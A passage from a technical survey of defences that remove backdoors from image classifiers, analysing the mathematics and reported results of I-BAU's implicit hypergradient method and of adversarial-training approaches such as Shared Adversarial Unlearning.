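Their other reason concerns the weight update. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the gradient of the maximum (how fast it changes as each weight changes) equals the gradient of $H$ with $\delta$ fixed at its maximising value, so the update can treat $\delta$ as a constant. In practice, the defender stops the search after a few steps, so $\delta$ is not the maximiser and the theorem doesn't apply.

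The theorem's formula can hold without convexity, so Zeng and colleagues overstate their case when they add that the theorem applies only to convex losses, which would rule out deep networks. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, derive the same formula for a smooth loss with a unique optimum that lies inside the allowed region, not on its edge, and moves smoothly as the other variables change. (They write about minima, but changing the sign of the loss turns a maximum into a minimum.) The remaining objection to alternation is that the trigger search stops before reaching the optimum.

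### The gradient with a moving perturbation

If the weights change, the search would have returned a different perturbation. I-BAU includes this dependence in the update. Write $\delta(\theta)$ for the perturbation that the search returns when the weights are $\theta$, and $\psi(\theta) = H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$ for the resulting loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\psi(\theta) = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta H}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{J^\top\,\nabla_\delta H}_{\text{indirect term}},$$

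where $J$, the response Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each value of $\delta(\theta)$ shifts when each weight changes. The direct term is what plain alternation uses. The indirect term adds the effect of the weights on the loss through the shift in $\delta$.

The two gradients $\nabla_\theta H$ and $\nabla_\delta H$ are easy to compute, because deep-learning software calculates derivatives with respect to weights and inputs automatically. The matrix $J$ is the hard part. To get a formula for it, suppose that the search has reached a stationary point, where no small change in $\delta$ raises or lowers the loss to first order:

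$$\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta) = 0.$$

If this holds for all nearby weights too, its left-hand side stays at zero as $\theta$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

$$H_{\delta\delta}\,J + H_{\delta\theta} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = -H_{\delta\delta}^{-1}\,H_{\delta\theta}.$$

Here $H_{\delta\delta}$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the perturbation, which describe its curvature, and $H_{\delta\theta}$ holds the mixed second derivatives. This is the implicit function theorem, and it requires that $H_{\delta\delta}$ can be inverted. Substituting the formula for $J$ gives the implicit hypergradient:

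$$\tilde\nabla\psi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta H - \big(H_{\delta\delta}^{-1}H_{\delta\theta}\big)^\top\,\nabla_\delta H.$$

Each round of the algorithm then has four steps:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. For $T$ steps, replace $\delta$ by $\delta + \alpha\nabla_\delta H$, which moves it a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest. After each step, if the norm of $\delta$ is above $C$, scale it back to $C$.
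3. Compute the implicit hypergradient at the $\delta$ that results.
4. Replace $\theta$ by $\theta - \beta\tilde\nabla\psi(\theta)$.

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. After $K$ rounds, the model is the purified model.

Computing $J$ in full would be impractical, since on CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 rows and a column for every weight. The defender needs only the product of $J^\top$ with $\nabla_\delta H$, and can get it by approximately solving a system of linear equations. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) analyses two solvers for this, of which the conjugate gradient method did best. Zeng and colleagues use five steps of the other, the fixed-point method, which starts from a rough answer and corrects it repeatedly. Both solvers need only the final $\delta$, whereas differentiating through every step of the search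 would require storing the whole path.

### When the indirect term helps

A problem with one weight and a perturbation of one number shows the correction at work. Let

$$H(\delta,\theta) = \theta\delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

For a given $\theta$, the loss is highest at $\delta = \theta$, where it equals $\theta^2/2$. The gradient of that highest loss is $\theta$, so at $\theta = 2$ the true gradient is 2.

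Now suppose the search starts at zero and stops halfway, at $\delta = 1$. The direct term is $\partial H/\partial\theta = \delta = 1$, only half the true gradient. For the indirect term, $\partial H/\partial\delta = \theta - \delta = 1$, the curvature is $-1$ and the mixed derivative is 1, so $J = -(-1)^{-1}\times 1 = 1$. The indirect term is $1\times 1 = 1$, and the sum is 2, exactly right. (The first version of the paper prints a plus sign before the correction in the algorithm listing, where the derivation has a minus. With the plus sign, the sum here would be $1 - 1 = 0$ and the weight would not move.)

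If the search had finished, at $\delta = 2$, the direct term would be 2 and the indirect term 0. In general, $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero at an exact optimum inside the limit, so the indirect term is zero whatever $J$ is. The indirect term therefore contributes only when the search is unfinished, and the formula for $J$ is then an approximation because its derivation assumed a finished search.

Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with optimisation methods that tolerate errors in the curvature they use. Ablin and colleagues give a more direct argument by comparing the errors of the two gradients. Close to the optimum, the error of the direct term alone is proportional to the error in $\delta$, whereas the error of the implicit hypergradient is proportional to its square. They also prove that the correction is exact for least-squares problems, which have constant curvature,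 as the example does.

Far from the optimum, there is no such promise. Take $H = \theta\delta - \delta^4/4$ at $\theta = 8$, where the maximum is at $\delta = 2$ and the true gradient is again 2:

| $\delta$ when the search stops | Direct term | Indirect term | Sum | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.900 | 0.105 | 2.005 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 2.333 | 3.333 | 2 |

The correction removes nearly all the error at 1.9, but at 1.0 it overshoots and leaves the sum further from the true value than the direct term alone.

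The size limit can cause a similar error. If the first example allows only $|\delta|\le 1$, the best permitted perturbation at $\theta = 2$ is $\delta = 1$, and the limit keeps it there when $\theta$ changes slightly. The highest loss is $\theta - \tfrac12$, with a gradient of 1, so the direct term is correct by itself. The formula still adds an indirect term of 1, because its derivation ignores the limit. At $\delta = 1$, the correction is therefore needed if the search stopped early, but not if it reached the limit. A large $C$ makes the second case less common.

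The five-step solver adds its own error. In the first example, without the limit, a fixed-point solver starting from zero with a step size of 0.1 (the learning rate Zeng and colleagues report) recovers only $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$ of the indirect term in five steps. The estimate is then 1.41, which is better than 1 but well short of 2. The size of this error in a real network depends on the network's curvature.

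The evidence that the hypergradient matters in practice comes from comparing I-BAU with the alternating method on the BadNets model. I-BAU reduced the ASR quickly and much more smoothly, often in a single round, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. However, I-BAU also replaces the off-the-shelf perturbation algorithm with gradient ascent on the average loss. Both suspected causes of instability therefore change at once, so the comparison can't show how much the indirect term contributed. Testing that would require running the same gradient ascent without the indirect term.

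### What the convergence theorem assumes

The convergence theorem bounds the difference between the implicit hypergradient and the gradient that a finished search would give. After $t$ steps,

$$\|\tilde\nabla\psi - \nabla\psi^*\| \le \Big(c_1 + c_2\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\Big)\rho(t) + c_3\,q^t.$$

The function $\rho(t)$ bounds the remaining error in the search and shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The number $q$ is below 1, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on the weights but not on $t$. The theorem assumes that the first and second derivatives of $H$ change at a limited rate, that the search converges to a unique $\delta(\theta)$, and that $H$ is strongly convex in $\delta$, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

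The last assumption is the opposite of what a maximising search needs, because gradient ascent on a strongly convex function moves away from the minimum. With $H = \delta^2/2$, each ascent step turns $\delta$ into $(1+\alpha)\delta$, so $\delta$ grows until it reaches the size limit instead of converging to a stationary point. For the ascent steps to converge, $H$ must be strongly concave, as in the example $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$.

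The mistake seems to come from borrowing a result by Grazzi and colleagues, who prove their bound for an inner problem that minimises a strongly convex loss by repeating the update $w - \alpha\nabla\ell(w)$. Zeng and colleagues change the minus to a plus for their maximisation but keep the convexity assumption. The proof in their appendix also differentiates the map as though the minus sign were still there. Replacing convexity with concavity and correcting the signs repairs the argument.

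Deep networks may not satisfy the corrected assumption either. Many use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions within which the class scores are linear functions of the pixels. The cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so within a region the loss is convex in $\delta$, whereas the search requires concavity. An isolated maximum can therefore occur only at a boundary between regions, where the second derivatives don't exist, or at the size limit on $\delta$, where the formula for $J$ doesn't apply. Zeng and colleagues used ELU units, a smoother alternative that allows curvature of either sign, but the loss still isn't guaranteed to be concave everywhere.

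The $\delta$ that maximizes the loss is also unlikely to be unique. A model with seven triggers has at least seven perturbations with a high loss. As training weakens one, the highest loss can jump to another, and a formula based on small shifts in $\delta$ can't describe that change.

Even where the assumptions hold, five solver steps may be too few. $q$ equals $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. For $\kappa = 100$, $q$ is 0.98 and $q^5$ is 0.90, so five steps reduce the last term of the bound by only a tenth. The theorem also covers only the accuracy of a single gradient. It doesn't show that repeated updates find $\theta^*$ or that the ASR falls, so the case for I-BAU depends on its experiments.

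### From the clean set to unseen images

Two further theorems ask whether robustness on the clean set carries over to unseen images. They assume that the clean images are a random sample from the same source as the images the model will meet later, and that there are limits on the sizes of the weights and the perturbation. For a linear classifier, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the chance of misclassifying an unseen image carrying the perturbation is at most

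$$\hat R_\gamma + \frac{2C_\theta(\chi + C)}{\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}.$$

Here, $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of perturbed clean images that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by less than a margin $\gamma$. The norms of the weights and the images are at most $C_\theta$ and $\chi$, respectively. The last two terms shrink as the number of clean images, $n$, grows.

A shared perturbation has an advantage here, because the corresponding bound for separate perturbations has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in its second term, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. Intuitively, a defender who fits the model against one pattern for all images has fewer ways to overfit than one who fits it against a different pattern for each. Zeng and colleagues use the same idea in their proof for neural networks, where they treat the shared $\delta$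 as a few extra parameters of the model.

These bounds guarantee little for a real classifier. With $\xi = 0.05$, the last term alone is 5 percentage points for 5,000 clean images and 37 points for 100. The neural-network bound also contains a term that grows with the product of all the layers' norms, and for a realistic network the bound on the error probability is far above 100%.

The experiments were more encouraging. After training a ResNet-18 network with I-BAU, Zeng and colleagues measured the difference between its error on triggered images from the clean set and on triggered test images. The difference was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000, so it shrank as $n$ grew, as the theorem suggests.

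They also compared three networks of different widths, meaning the size of the largest layer, and found gaps of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.24 points for widths of 512, 832 and 1,024. They say this agrees with the theorem, but their bound grows with width, while the measured gaps shrink. This doesn't contradict the bound, since the true gap may be anywhere below it. The three networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

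### Results on single and multiple triggers

The main experiments use a simplified VGG, a small image classifier with six convolutional layers. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images and trained each model for 50 epochs. They gave the defender 5,000 images from the test set and measured CA and ASR on the rest.

"Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient" compares I-BAU with six other defences. The first three are Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR. The fourth, fine-pruning, removes neurons and then fine-tunes the model on clean images. The fifth, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), fine-tunes one copy of the model as a teacher and trains another copy to imitate it. The sixth adds noise during training and severely reduced accuracy on clean images in nearly every test.

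The table gives four of the CIFAR-10 tests. "Smooth" is a trigger designed to leave no obvious trace in the image's frequency spectrum. The last row combines seven triggers, each with its own target class. Each cell gives CA, then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 84.8 / 99.8 | 83.1 / 34.0 | 81.2 / 89.8 | 77.5 / 13.0 | 82.3 / 13.0 |
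| Smooth | 85.3 / 99.2 | 83.7 / 46.9 | 82.7 / 9.4 | 77.2 / 54.4 | 83.5 / 18.3 |
| All-to-all | 86.4 / 85.0 | 85.4 / 82.9 | 84.5 / 66.5 | 75.7 / 2.3 | 80.3 / 10.5 |
| Seven triggers | 86.0 / 98.4 | no trigger found | 83.4 / 73.2 | 77.4 / 10.9 | 77.4 / 13.0 |

The formulation should help against the Blended and all-to-all attacks, and it did. Neural Cleanse left a third of Blended's effect in place, as expected, because its search favours small patches. It was nearly useless against the all-to-all attack, where every class is a target. On Blended, I-BAU matched NAD's ASR with almost five points more clean accuracy. On the all-to-all attack, NAD reduced ASR further than I-BAU did, but it lost almost eleven points of clean accuracy, while I-BAU lost six.

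Against Smooth, I-BAU left an ASR of 18.3%, well above the 10% that random guessing would give, and fine-pruning did better. Against the seven triggers, I-BAU did no better than NAD, lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy and needed more than 200 rounds. On BadNets, the simplest attack, I-BAU left an ASR of 12.3%, compared with 8.8% for Neural Cleanse and 8.1% for TABOR. But I-BAU was more consistent than the other defences. Across the seven single-target attacks and the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, it never left an ASR above 20% or lost more than ten points of clean accuracy, while each of the others did one or the other at least three times.

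These CIFAR-10 figures depend on when the experimenters stopped unlearning. Clean accuracy on this dataset falls as unlearning continues, so Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU at the point where its clean accuracy had dropped to about the level of the most effective competing defence. This makes the ASR comparison fairer, although the match is rough in places, such as the Blended row. It also means that the clean accuracies partly reflect the choice of stopping point. A real defender could track the fall in clean accuracy but would have neither the ASR nor a competitor's result to help decide when to stop.

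On GTSRB, I-BAU ran for a fixed 100 rounds instead, and the results were better. It reduced ASR to 5.0% on Blended, 0.2% on Smooth and 0.04% on the all-to-all attack, compared with 33.3%, 0.5% and 47.1% for TABOR. Clean accuracy rose from about 97% to 99% because the 5,000 clean images served as extra training data. NAD's clean accuracy fell below 50% in all eight one-trigger tests, but this reflects a poor setting for NAD more than a success for I-BAU, since NAD's standard preprocessing flips images at random and a mirrored traffic sign can mean something else.

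Seven triggers on GTSRB target 7 of 43 classes instead of 7 of 10, and several defences worked. I-BAU had an average ASR of 4.2%, DeepInspect 7.2% and fine-pruning 9.4%, all with clean accuracy above 99%. The advantage of not having to identify target classes is large only when they make up a large share of all classes.

I-BAU also depends less on a high poisoning rate than some other defenses do, though not less than Neural Cleanse in the one case tested. For the Trojan watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, I-BAU left an ASR of 3.4% when 20% of the training images were poisoned, 9.8% at 5% and 13.1% at 0.5%. Neural Cleanse left 6.0%, 5.6% and 12.9% at the same rates.

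### Triggers that one added pattern cannot reproduce

The theorems do not cover WaNet and IAD, whose triggers are not one fixed $\delta$. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU against both, using a larger network for CIFAR-10. I-BAU cut WaNet's ASR from 99.6% to 10.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.9%. It cut IAD's ASR from 99.2% to 9.6% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point.

A third test used a hidden-trigger attack, in which the attacker poisons the training set with images altered by computed noise instead of stamping the trigger on them. I-BAU reduced the attack's ASR from 89.0% to 11.1% after 20 rounds and to 0.2% after 90. Clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 84.1%, because the attack had damaged the model. In a fourth test, the attacker replaced whole images with one picture of Hello Kitty. I-BAU removed that backdoor within three rounds, but there is only one triggered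 image to test, so the ASR can only be 0% or 100%.

It is unclear why unlearning a fixed pattern should also disable a warp, and Zeng and colleagues leave the question to future work. A backdoored model may respond to a whole family of inputs, as Qiao and colleagues found for patches, and some fixed patterns may activate the same internal features as the warp. The settings also varied between these tests, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for WaNet and 0.1 for the Hello Kitty replacement. Neither run had a norm limit beyond the valid pixel range. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to choose one setting for all of them. The 2026 re-runs of I-BAU under another team's settings are a useful check on these figures.

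### A hundred clean images, and the time it takes

I-BAU reportedly works with only 100 clean images, ten per class. The test used the CIFAR-10 model with the Trojan watermark trigger. Before repair, the model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an attack success rate of 99.96%.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.4 / 6.5 | 80.6 / 10.1 | 46.8 / 7.1 | 82.2 / 7.0 |
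| 500 | 78.2 / 25.7 | 80.2 / 1.1 | 38.5 / 9.1 | 80.1 / 5.2 |
| 100 | 84.1 / 99.9 | 69.5 / 1.1 | 36.1 / 5.8 | 76.9 / 4.0 |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse had practically no effect, and NAD ruined the classifier. I-BAU reduced ASR to 4.0% with a CA of 76.9%, a loss of eight points. DeepInspect reduced ASR further but lost fifteen points of CA. With 500 images, DeepInspect did slightly better than I-BAU on both measures.

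This test covers only one trigger, and it is a favourable case. Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more easily than others, probably because the attacker optimised them. The test does not show that 100 images would be enough for Blended or Smooth, which left higher ASRs than the Trojan watermark even with 5,000 images.

The speed claim is better supported, with some qualifications. Zeng and colleagues timed how long each defence took to bring ASR below 20% in attacks with one trigger and one target. I-BAU took 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 384.92 seconds for Neural Cleanse, and 7.84 seconds on GTSRB, compared with 1,864.96 seconds. Going from 10 classes to 43 made Neural Cleanse take almost five times as long but barely slowed I-BAU, which does not loop over classes.

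According to the paper's summary, I-BAU is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient competing defence, but the paper's own timings give smaller ratios. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning took 45.33 seconds, 6.6 times as long as I-BAU, and NAD took 79.90 seconds, 11.7 times as long. On GTSRB, NAD was the fastest competitor and took about 10 times as long as I-BAU. Fine-pruning is also an odd baseline for speed, since on CIFAR-10 it brought ASR below 20% for only one of the single-target attacks.

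Twenty per cent is also a lenient threshold, and the time grows with the number of rounds. The example run in the official code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses three rounds and five solver steps, while BackdoorBench's re-implementation, *defense.i_bau*, defaults to ten of each. The 100 rounds on GTSRB and the 200 or more for seven triggers take far longer than the seconds reported in the headline result.

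The number of rounds needed also depended on the hardware. Zeng and colleagues report that the same experiments took more rounds on two other models of graphics processor, and they advise anyone reproducing their exact results to use the same model they did. Processors differ slightly in how they round numbers, but this should barely affect a stable procedure. If rounding was the cause, I-BAU is steadier than plain alternation but still sensitive to small disturbances, and a defender with no trigger to test against can't tell how many rounds are enough.

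## Training against adversarial examples made for each image: SAU

I-BAU adds one perturbation to every image, which suits a BadNets square better than the image-specific triggers of IAD and ISSBA. Adversarial training gives each image its own perturbation by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of perturbations that the search may use. Usually $\mathcal S$ contains every change whose L∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value, is at most some limit $\rho$.

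The standard algorithm for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from zero or a small random perturbation and repeats

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i}\ell)\big).$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into $+1$, $0$ or $-1$, so each pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ then moves the perturbation to the nearest point in $\mathcal S$, which for an L∞ limit means clipping each entry to between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. For example, take $\rho = 8/255$ and $\eta = 2/255$. If increasing a pixel value raises the loss at every iteration, its total change grows by $2/255$ per iteration until it reaches $8/255$ after the fourth, and clipping keeps it there after the fifth. SAU then updates the weights on the perturbed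 images with their true labels.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that training a network to ignore small changes to its input can make it more vulnerable to a backdoor, even though such a network might be expected to ignore a small trigger too. They put a sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the target class, left the labels unchanged, and trained networks on the resulting data. For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained network. Each cell in the table gives CA, then ASR, in per cent.

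| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 / 17.2 | 98.8 / 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 64.1 | 79.3 / 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 / 3.9 | 55.5 / 65.4 |

Even a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 went from an ASR of 31.1% to 69.8%.

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) argues that PGD makes faint patterns unreliable clues to the label, so the network comes to rely on features that the perturbations cannot erase, such as a sticker that appears only on pictures of one class. Maps of which pixels most affect the output support this, since the adversarially trained network depended more on features a person would recognise. But the success rate also rose, from 33.5% to 72.4%, for a subtler trigger that only removed the blue from a small region, which is harder to call a high-level feature. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer preferred the narrower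 claim that robust models tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class of the image, which fits the experiment better than a general trade-off does.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the size and kind of perturbation. With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, ASR rose as the L∞ limit grew and was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial perturbations, which move pixels instead of recolouring them, brought ASR close to zero at a clean accuracy of about 85%, perhaps because moving the pixels distorts the patch. Spatial perturbations did not work well against Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image, but an L∞ limit of only 4/255 gave an ASR of 4.6%. Every kind of perturbation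 they tried worked against WaNet.

The search for harmful perturbations was also necessary. At about the same clean accuracy, training with random noise left Blended with an ASR of 56.9%, and training with random spatial changes left BadNets with 45.0%. Gao and colleagues then trained against L∞ and spatial perturbations together. On CIFAR-10, this gave an average ASR of 2.4% over seven attacks, but average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% without a defence to 81.6%.

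An attacker can also design a trigger to withstand adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests a backdoor, Grond, whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three network designs much more robust to PGD but did not lower Grond's ASR.

Weng's and Gao's networks saw triggered images throughout training, so each pass over the data could strengthen the link between trigger and target class. A defender who fine-tunes on a clean set has no triggered images to learn from, and the trade-off need not carry over. Weng and colleagues even found that trigger inversion followed by fine-tuning worked better on adversarially trained models. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 1.2%, against 39.3% on an ordinarily trained model. (The ordinary model had learned its backdoor from wrongly labelled images and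 the other from correctly labelled ones, so the training method is not the only difference.)

### What a backdoored model's adversarial examples look like

Fine-tuning on adversarial examples can remove a backdoor only if some of them resemble triggered images. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that many do. They generated adversarial examples by raising the loss on the true label, without aiming for a particular class. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, the misclassified images spread evenly over the other classes. On models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% went to the backdoor's target class, whichever class that was, and the same pattern appeared with other attacks. These images also produced features much closer to those of triggered images than a clean model's adversarial examples did. Mu and colleagues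 suspect that the search finds the neurons that the backdoor uses, because activating them is an easy way to change the label.

They also prove a result for a linear classifier with a fixed added trigger $P$, and conclude that the adversarial perturbation is very similar to $P$. The bound is weaker than that. It gives a minimum for the share of the perturbation's length that lies along $P$, and even when the classifier separates the clean data by an enormous margin, this minimum only approaches

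$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}} \approx 0.38,$$

which allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the two. For comparison, two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have an overlap of about 0.02. So the theorem establishes a real connection for linear models, but hardly a close likeness.

Progressive Backdoor Erasing fine-tunes the model on adversarial examples with true labels, then on the unaltered images to recover accuracy. One pass is enough if the defender has a set of clean images. Otherwise, the defender runs the process on a random sample of the suspect training data, uses the partly repaired model to pick out images that look clean, and repeats the process with those.

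If the model classifies about 40% of adversarial examples as the target class, ordinary adversarial training also has to correct the roughly 60% that the model assigns to other classes.

### Shared adversarial examples

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents SAU, a method that tries to separate the adversarial examples that matter for the backdoor from the rest. It compares the model being repaired with a frozen copy of the backdoored model.

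Let $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ be the label from the backdoored model, $f_\theta(x)$ the label from the purified one, $t$ the target class and $x^{\text{trig}}$ the image $x$ with the trigger. Over the $M$ clean images that do not belong to class $t$, the backdoor risk and the adversarial risk are

$$R_{\text{bd}}(\theta) = \frac1M\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(x_i^{\text{trig}})=t\big],\qquad R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \frac1M\sum_i\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\big].$$

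The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Backdoor risk is the ASR on the clean set, which the defender cannot compute without the trigger. Adversarial risk is the share of images that some permitted perturbation causes the model to misclassify. If $\mathcal S$ contains the change that the trigger makes to each image, then $R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{adv}}$, because a successful trigger is then a permitted perturbation that causes an error.

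This bound can be very loose. Wei and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to a Tiny-ImageNet model with a Blended backdoor and measured a gap of 96.41 percentage points between the two risks. At that point the trigger worked on fewer than 4% of images, but nearly every image still had some harmful perturbation, so almost all the errors left for training to correct were unrelated to the backdoor.

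An adversarial example is shared if both models get it wrong and give it the same wrong label. Here are five perturbed images during a repair, with "aeroplane" as the target class:

| True class | Backdoored model | Purified model | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | aeroplane | aeroplane | yes |
| ship | lorry | lorry | yes |
| dog | dog | cat | no, only the purified model is wrong |
| frog | aeroplane | deer | no, the wrong labels differ |
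| horse | aeroplane | horse | no, the purified model is right |

The purified model misclassifies four of the five images, but only the cat and the ship are shared adversarial examples. It still misclassifies the frog, but not as the class the attacker wanted. The dog's perturbation never fooled the backdoored model, so it isn't a working trigger for that image. The ship seems to reflect an ordinary weakness that both models have, but the defender keeps it as a shared example because they don't know that the target class is "aeroplane".

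### The bound

Let $D$ be the set of images on which the trigger works in the backdoored model, so $f_{\text{bd}}(x^{\text{trig}})=t$ for every image $x$ in $D$. If the trigger still works on $x$ after the repair, then $f_\theta(x^{\text{trig}})=t$. Both models give the same wrong label, so the triggered image is a shared adversarial example. Removing every shared example for the images in $D$ would therefore disable the trigger on all of them.

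Images outside $D$ resisted the trigger to begin with. Fine-tuning could make them vulnerable, so for these the bound counts any error by the purified model:

$$R_{\text{sub}}(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_i\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}\begin{cases}\mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)=f_{\text{bd}}(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\big] & x_i\in D,\\[2pt] \mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\big] & x_i\notin D.\end{cases}$$

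This gives $R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{sub}}\le R_{\text{adv}}$. To check this on the table, suppose that the trigger is the perturbation in each row and the only one permitted. The trigger still works only on the cat, so $R_{\text{bd}}=1/5$. Of the three images in $D$ (the cat, frog and horse), only the cat is shared. The ship and the dog are outside $D$, and the purified model gets both wrong. So $R_{\text{sub}}=3/5$ and $R_{\text{adv}}=4/5$.

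The defender knows neither $D$ nor $t$. Wei and colleagues therefore treat every clean image as if it belonged to $D$, including images of the target class, and minimise the shared risk

$$R_{\text{share}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)=f_{\text{bd}}(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\big],$$

where $N$ is the size of the whole clean set. In the table this is 2/5. It is no longer a strict upper bound, but the error is limited:

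$$R_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\le \frac NM R_{\text{share}}(\theta) + \big(1-\text{ASR before repair}\big).$$

With ten classes of equal size and a backdoor that originally worked on 95% of images, the backdoor risk is at most 1.11 times the shared risk plus five percentage points. The approximation is better for stronger backdoors.

The same argument applies to models with several triggers or targets, and to universal perturbations if the trigger is a fixed added pattern. A defender who knows the target class can count only the shared examples that both models assign to it. This tightens the bound and would remove the ship from the table.

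### Loss terms and training loop

Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so SAU replaces them with smooth losses. Write $\tilde x_i=x_i+\delta_i$, let $p(x;\theta)$ be the model's class probabilities, and let $\theta_{\text{bd}}$ be the frozen weights. The inner problem looks for a shared example for each image:

$$\delta_i^*=\arg\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}\ \lambda_3 L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_4 L_{\text{share}},$$

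$$L_{\text{adv}}=\tfrac12\big[\text{CE}(p(\tilde x_i;\theta),y_i)+\text{CE}(p(\tilde x_i;\theta_{\text{bd}}),y_i)\big],\qquad L_{\text{share}}=-\text{JS}\big(p(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,p(\tilde x_i;\theta_{\text{bd}})\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ is high when both models give the true label a low probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match, which is why it has a minus sign.

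The outer problem updates the weights on these examples and on the clean images:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda_1\,\text{CE}(p(x_i;\theta),y_i)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{sar}}\Big],\qquad L_{\text{sar}}=-\mathbf 1[\tilde y_i\neq y_i]\,\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y_i}(\tilde x_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the backdoored model's label for the perturbed image. If that label is "aeroplane" for a cat, and the model under repair gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11. The term is zero if the backdoored model classifies the perturbed image correctly. Unlike I-BAU, this term does not train the model to label the perturbed cat "cat", only to stop labelling it "aeroplane".

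The training loop is short:

1. Copy the backdoored model. Freeze one copy and train the other.
2. For each small batch of clean images, run PGD on the inner objective to get one perturbation per image.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the trainable copy on the outer objective.
4. Repeat for the chosen number of epochs.

So SAU goes back to plain alternation, without an implicit hypergradient. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ to 1 and $\lambda_3$ to 0.01. The small $\lambda_3$ gives agreement far more weight than the size of the error, except at the start. At that point the two copies are identical, so the divergence is zero for any input and only $L_{\text{adv}}$ guides the search.

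PGD takes five steps with an L∞ limit of 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1, over six times the usual 8/255. The step size is also 0.2, so the first step from a zero perturbation can change pixels by the full limit. This search is fast but crude, and a low shared loss after five steps doesn't prove that no shared adversarial example remains.

Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages from its training data. Mixing clean and perturbed images from a small clean set can distort these averages and reduce accuracy on clean images, so SAU keeps the averages fixed, as the I-BAU code also does.

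### Where the saving in accuracy comes from

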